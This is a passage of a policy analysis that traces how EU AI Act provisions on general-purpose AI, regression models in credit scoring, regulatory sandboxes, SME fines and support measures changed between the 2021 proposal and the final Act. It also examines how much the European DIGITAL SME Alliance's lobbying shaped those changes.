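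The Alliance also argued that checking a model once, before it is sold, is cheaper than having every customer try to, because a handful of companies develop these models and potentially hundreds of smaller ones build on them. It therefore wanted the developers to make their systems conform "as much as possible" before sale and to carry "a fair share of the burden", though it did not specify how large that share would be.

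BSA (2022), the trade association of the business software industry, had called for the opposite on 27 September, when it and nine other associations urged lawmakers to reject the proposals to include general-purpose AI. It argued that including such AI would overturn the risk-based approach, put "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI", harm open-source development and slow the uptake of AI. The first two objections are serious because most customers may use a language model to draft emails, and its developer cannot assess the risks of a hiring tool it does not know exists.

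Both camps appealed to much the same principle but drew opposite conclusions. *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'* (Morrison, 2022) quotes BSA's Matteo Quattrocchi as saying that obligations should go to whoever is best placed to meet them. *AI Regulation and its Impact on SMEs* (Manelli) describes a webinar on the French Council presidency's proposals, where the Commission official Irina Orssich argued that providers had been involved since the initial design and were better equipped to comply than users. The developer knows the model best, but the firm that builds on it knows how it will be used, so neither can do the whole assessment alone.

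In its statement, the Alliance also accused large technology companies of using shell organisations that pose as representatives of small firms, and cited a letter from three members of the European Parliament. BSA led the September statement under its own name, and the accusation does not address the arguments in that statement.

The European Parliament's draft opinion had suggested a compromise in March 2022, seven months before the Alliance's statement. Its recital 70a treated general-purpose AI as having no intended purpose. Whoever gave it a purpose, or built it into a system covered by the Act, would become the provider. The model's developer was to help with technical expertise, without giving up trade secrets, and to register in an EU database, so that the burden would not fall "solely on SMEs and start-ups". A small firm that became the provider would get help but stay legally responsible,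 whereas the Alliance wanted the model itself to meet the requirements as far as possible.

The final Act gives developers of general-purpose models several duties, including providing documentation to firms that build on their models. A firm that turns such a model into a high-risk product is still that product's provider. If a firm makes another provider's system high-risk, Article 25, as amended in July 2026, also requires the original provider to disclose known limitations and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A large developer could include that prohibition in its standard terms, and its small customers would then lose this help.

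### Simple models under the final Act

The final Act dropped the list of techniques. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Credit scoring is still on the high-risk list, and lawmakers added risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, provided that the provider documents its assessment and registers the system. But the exemption never applies to systems that profile individuals, which credit scoring normally does. Whether the regression used by the bank in the example counts as high-risk therefore depends largely on whether it "infers" its outputs.

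Under the Commission's guidelines, linear and logistic regression may fall outside the definition, but the guidelines are not binding and leave the matter to case-by-case assessment. The German Association of Actuaries' *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026) asks for an explicit exclusion, arguing that experts fix the equation in advance and that the model does not change itself during use. The second point is weak because under the definition a system "may" adapt but does not have to. The first is better but incomplete, since experts choose the variables while the computer estimates the weights from data. The actuaries also make a stronger, practical argument that insurers have one fewer reason to choose a readable model if the same duties apply to an opaque one.

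In March 2026 the European Central Bank (2026) renewed its request with fewer conditions. It asked that the Act exclude generalised linear models, a family that includes both kinds of regression, from the high-risk category when banks use them as standalone models for credit scoring, because a small and stable set of parameters fully explains their results. It no longer required that the model's impact be minor, but it also left out decision trees. The amendments of July 2026 did not change the definition of AI.

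## Sandboxes, support for small firms and the debates in Parliament and Council

The Commission tried to offset the burden on small firms with three articles on innovation. In its open letter of October 2022, the Alliance asked lawmakers to go further.

### What Articles 53 to 55 offered

Article 53 of the proposal allowed national authorities or the European Data Protection Supervisor to set up regulatory sandboxes. A firm would take part for a limited time and follow a specific plan. If a test revealed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the firm would have to reduce the risk immediately or stop. But no country had to open a sandbox, and the Commission left the rules on eligibility and selection to later legislation.

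Article 54 let participants reuse personal data collected for other purposes, under strict conditions, to develop AI in the public interest, for instance to fight crime or control disease. The article would have been of little use to a start-up selling recruitment software.

Article 55 contained the measures for small firms. Member states had to give them priority access to sandboxes, run awareness campaigns and, "where appropriate", open a channel for their questions. Notified bodies had to reduce their fees in proportion to a firm's size and market. The discount did not help firms that assessed their own systems, as most providers under Annex III would, and it was modest for the others. Halving the Commission's estimated cost of a documentation review would have saved a firm at most €3,750, while a new quality management system cost at least €193,000.

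The article also covered fewer firms than the Alliance represents. It applied only to "small-scale providers", which the proposal defined as micro and small enterprises, those with fewer than 50 staff. The 150-employee firm in Intellera's cost model is an SME under EU rules but would not have qualified for priority or lower fees.

### "Without fear of reproach"

In its April 2021 release, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance wrote that sandboxes would allow smaller businesses to experiment "without fear of reproach". Article 53(4) of the proposal contradicted this by keeping participants liable under EU and national law for any harm their experiments caused to third parties. The authorities also kept their supervisory and corrective powers, and the article did not protect participants from fines.

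If a start-up tested recruitment software on real applicants and the software rejected some of them because of their sex, those applicants could sue the start-up even though a regulator had approved the test. The Alliance's remark is true only in the weaker sense that a regulator which had approved and watched the test would probably warn the firm before punishing it.

The Council's general approach of December 2022 came closer to what the Alliance had described. It barred authorities from fining sandbox participants who kept to the plan and followed official guidance in good faith. Article 57(12) of the final Act has a similar rule, though firms must still compensate anyone they harm.

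### Who gets in and who pays

In an August 2021 paper, Small Business Standards (SBS) asked what a regulatory sandbox was, noting that the German version of the proposal called it a "Reallabor", or real-world laboratory. It also asked who would get access, who would pay for the sandboxes and who would cover the extra work SMEs would have to do to get in. Despite these questions, the paper suggests sandboxes as one way to support firms that face certification costs.

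The proposal did not specify who would pay for access to the sandboxes. Under Article 58 of the final Act, access is free for SMEs, apart from exceptional costs that authorities may recover. But the firm's staff still have to write the application, agree on a plan and report the results, which may well be the main expense for a company of eight people. At the end, the firm gets a report that regulators and notified bodies must take favourably into account. Unlike a harmonised standard, the report does not give a presumption of compliance, so the firm still has to complete its conformity assessment.

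The final Act gives priority access to sandboxes to all SMEs with a registered office or branch in the EU, so medium-sized firms now qualify. Because SMEs make up 99% of EU companies, as SBS pointed out, this priority does little for the smallest firms, which now have to compete for places with companies of 200 people.

### The seven requests

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance made seven requests in the open letter:

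1. Authorities should have to give SMEs guidance on the Act, because small firms have no teams of in-house lawyers.
2. Sandboxes should be mandatory, and a "sandboxing programme" should set minimum standards across the EU for the support they provide.
3. SMEs should take an active part in writing standards.
4. Fines should match the realities of small developers and providers.
5. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the national authorities, should monitor innovation as well as compliance.
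6. Lawmakers should balance obligations fairly between large technology developers and the smaller firms that use their systems.
7. Europe should invest in its own digital infrastructure.

In its summary of the letter, the Alliance doesn't say how low the fines should be or what the Board should measure, so it is hard to judge whether lawmakers met these requests in full. The seventh request was largely outside the Act's scope, because the Act regulates products and has no budget for infrastructure.

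The Alliance's strongest request concerned fines. Article 71 of the proposal set a maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for breaching most of the rules. For prohibited practices and breaches of the data requirements, the maximum was €30 million or 6%. The article told member states to consider the interests and economic viability of small providers, but it did not lower the maximum for them. The percentage exceeded the fixed sum only for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so the maximum for every SME was the fixed sum.

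The general approach capped fines for SMEs at half the usual percentages and removed the fixed sum. In the final Act, the maximum for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of turnover, and for SMEs Article 99(6) applies whichever is lower. The table shows the maximum fine for an ordinary breach by a high-risk provider:

| Yearly turnover | Proposal | General approach | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million | €20 million | €40,000 | €60,000 |
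| €10 million | €20 million | €200,000 | €300,000 |
| €40 million | €20 million | €800,000 | €1.2 million |

Regulators were unlikely to fine a firm ten times its turnover, so the practical risk was lower than the proposal's figures imply. But a small firm's investors and insurers would still have had to take the possibility seriously.

### From the proposal to the final Act

In the Parliament, the industry committee (ITRE) did the most work on these articles. Its rapporteur, Eva Maydell, wrote in a draft opinion of 3 March 2022 that the Act "does not go far enough in supporting innovation". She proposed an EU AI Regulatory Sandboxing Programme, run by the Commission with the member states. Participants would get help with compliance research, standards documents and certification, as well as access to testing facilities and lists of investors. The programme would have separate sandboxes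 for physical products and for software, and the Commission would start each phase only after the previous one had succeeded.

Maydell also replaced "small-scale providers" with "SMEs and start-ups" throughout Article 55, which extended the article to medium-sized firms. Her weaker amendments on fines gave SMEs a month to complete missing information before a fine and moved breaches of the data rules into the lower band, but left the €20 million maximum in place. Another amendment let SMEs submit equivalent documents instead of the full technical documentation. The general approach has a very similar exception, and the final Act allows SMEs a simplified form.

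The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), adopted by 61 votes to 2 on 14 June, keeps the sandboxing programme and adds that the criteria for access must be transparent and competitive. It contains no amendment on fines. It drops Maydell's plan for the Board to scan for emerging trends every year, and proposes an advisory council with members from industry, research and civil society.

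| Request | Proposal, 2021 | ITRE opinion, June 2022 | General approach, December 2022 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory sandboxes | Optional | EU programme, but national sandboxes optional | Optional | At least one per country, alone or shared (Article 57) |
| Guidance for SMEs | Channel for questions "where appropriate" | Existing channels, and new ones where appropriate | Adds templates and an information website | Channels, templates and a website (Article 62) |
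| Lower fines for SMEs | Authorities consider their interests | No change | Half the usual percentages | Lower of fixed sum and percentage (Article 99) |
| Board that monitors innovation | Not among its tasks | Advisory council | Standing group for stakeholders | Opinions on competitiveness and AI uptake, plus an advisory forum |

The Alliance did well on paper. The Commission's answer in the European Parliament's *Parliamentary question* (2024) describes creating sandboxes as an obligation on member states, and artificialintelligenceact.eu counts 38 mentions of SMEs in the final Act, against 11 of civil society. But such mentions are easy for legislators to add. In October 2025 Toffaletti still listed the national sandboxes, originally due by 2 August 2026, among the missing tools.

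The general approach was more generous than the final Act in exempting most micro-enterprises from the quality management system altogether. This would have removed the largest of the disputed costs for firms with fewer than ten staff. The final Act gave them only the simplified version that all SMEs may now use.

In its omnibus of November 2025, the European Commission also proposed extending the Act's simplifications for SMEs to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the SME definition but have fewer than 750 staff. The German AI association KIBV (2026) supported this, arguing that the original clause on innovation support had left out a critical group. The benefit for the smallest firms is doubtful, because they would have to share places and officials' time with larger companies where these are limited.

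### Documented contacts

In October 2021 the European DIGITAL SME Alliance announced that it would approach members of the Parliament in the coming months. The best-documented result is a 90-minute online workshop on 9 March 2022, hosted by Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead members on the Act. According to the Alliance's *The European AI Act and digital SMEs*, the workshop was meant to put SMEs' perspective on the agenda and "give input to policymakers in the Parliament".

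Tudorache spoke and then joined a panel with four people from small AI companies. The European Cluster Collaboration Platform lists two of them, Thomas Bäck and Emilia Tantar, as contributors to the Alliance's 2021 position paper. Tudorache therefore heard the Alliance's case from people who had helped write it, three months before the deadline for amendments.

The open letter followed in October. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance says it presented the letter, which had 60 signatories, to "the relevant MEPs working on this file", but does not name the MEPs. On 15 November, Toffaletti spoke at a Euractiv conference on the Act's costs for SMEs. The other speakers included Kilian Gross of the Commission, Josianne Cutajar, a member of ITRE, and Pellegrino, whose cost study had reached milder conclusions than the Alliance had. ITRE had already voted by then, and the Council would adopt its position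 three weeks later.

The Alliance is not known to have had contact with the Council or any national government. In its announcements, it names Commission officials and members of the Parliament, but no minister, ministry or Council presidency. Its national member associations may have lobbied their own governments, but this is speculation.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence* mentions "countless meetings with key stakeholders" and says that the Alliance submitted amendments on sandboxes, contractual clauses and standardisation. It does not say who received them or whether anyone tabled them. The Parliament's position of June 2023 added an article against unfair contract terms imposed on SMEs, but the final Act dropped it. The article resembled a rule in the Commission's 2022 proposal for a Data Act, so it may not have come from the Alliance.

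### Who influenced whom

The open letter came too late to explain most of the changes in 2022. ITRE had voted four months earlier, and a Council of the EU document shows that the French presidency, which ended in June 2022, had already redrafted the articles on innovation and added an Article 55a. The lower fines for SMEs are the closest match between the letter and the Council's general approach, but the Alliance had no known contact with the Council.

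The sandboxing programme in the letter probably came from Maydell, who had proposed it seven months earlier with the same aim of minimum standards across the EU. Before her proposal, SBS had asked what a sandbox was and suggested sandboxes as one possible form of support, but had not proposed an EU programme. The Alliance's October 2021 article did not mention sandboxes. Someone from the Alliance may have suggested the programme to Maydell privately, but there is no published evidence of this.

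The move to mandatory sandboxes fits the timing of the Alliance's letter better. The Council's general approach left sandboxes optional, while the Parliament's text of June 2023, eight months after the letter, required at least one in every country. But several others also promoted sandboxes. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), which represents much larger companies, had called for them in its manifesto for the parliamentary term and ran its own trial with start-ups and SMEs. Spain and the Commission had presented a pilot sandbox in June 2022.

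Tudorache's amendments give little evidence that the workshop changed the text. Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş Tudorache related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists one from 13 June 2022 that adds "a particular focus on SMEs and start-ups" to a recital on the Act's aims. The Alliance would have welcomed the phrase, but Maydell's draft had used almost the same words six days before the workshop.

There is much better evidence in the reasons Maydell gave for her amendments. Several of them repeat the SBS reply of August 2021, to which the Alliance had contributed:

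| Subject | SBS, August 2021 | Maydell's draft, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake notices | "hidden in general terms of business, for example" | "hidden in general terms of business, for example" |
| Standards | "written in a way that will be non-practical" | "written in a way that would not be feasible" |
| Costs | "external consultancy + internal costs + auditing cost" | "external consultancy, internal costs and auditing costs" |

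One such match could be chance, but three are hard to explain unless Maydell or her staff had read the SBS reply or a text derived from it. SBS had given a single figure of €5,000 to €7,000, but the draft separates the cost of compliance from the notified body's fee, as the Commission had done. The SBS points may have reached Maydell's office through the Alliance's own position paper of September 2021 or a conversation with Alliance staff. Neither version of the ITRE opinion lists the organisations that Maydell consulted.

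ITRE did not adopt all the matching passages. Its final opinion defines deepfakes but leaves out Maydell's amendment on how users must disclose them. The passage on costs accompanied a proposal that the Commission regularly assess what certification and compliance cost SMEs, and ITRE strengthened this by asking the Commission to work with member states to lower those costs. Recital 143 of the final Act says nearly the same. *AI Act*, an assessment by Ireland's Department of Enterprise of the law's effects on SMEs, lists this among the Act's support measures. The wording can therefore be traced from SBS's complaint about missing costs to the final law, although a recital does not oblige the Commission to lower the costs.
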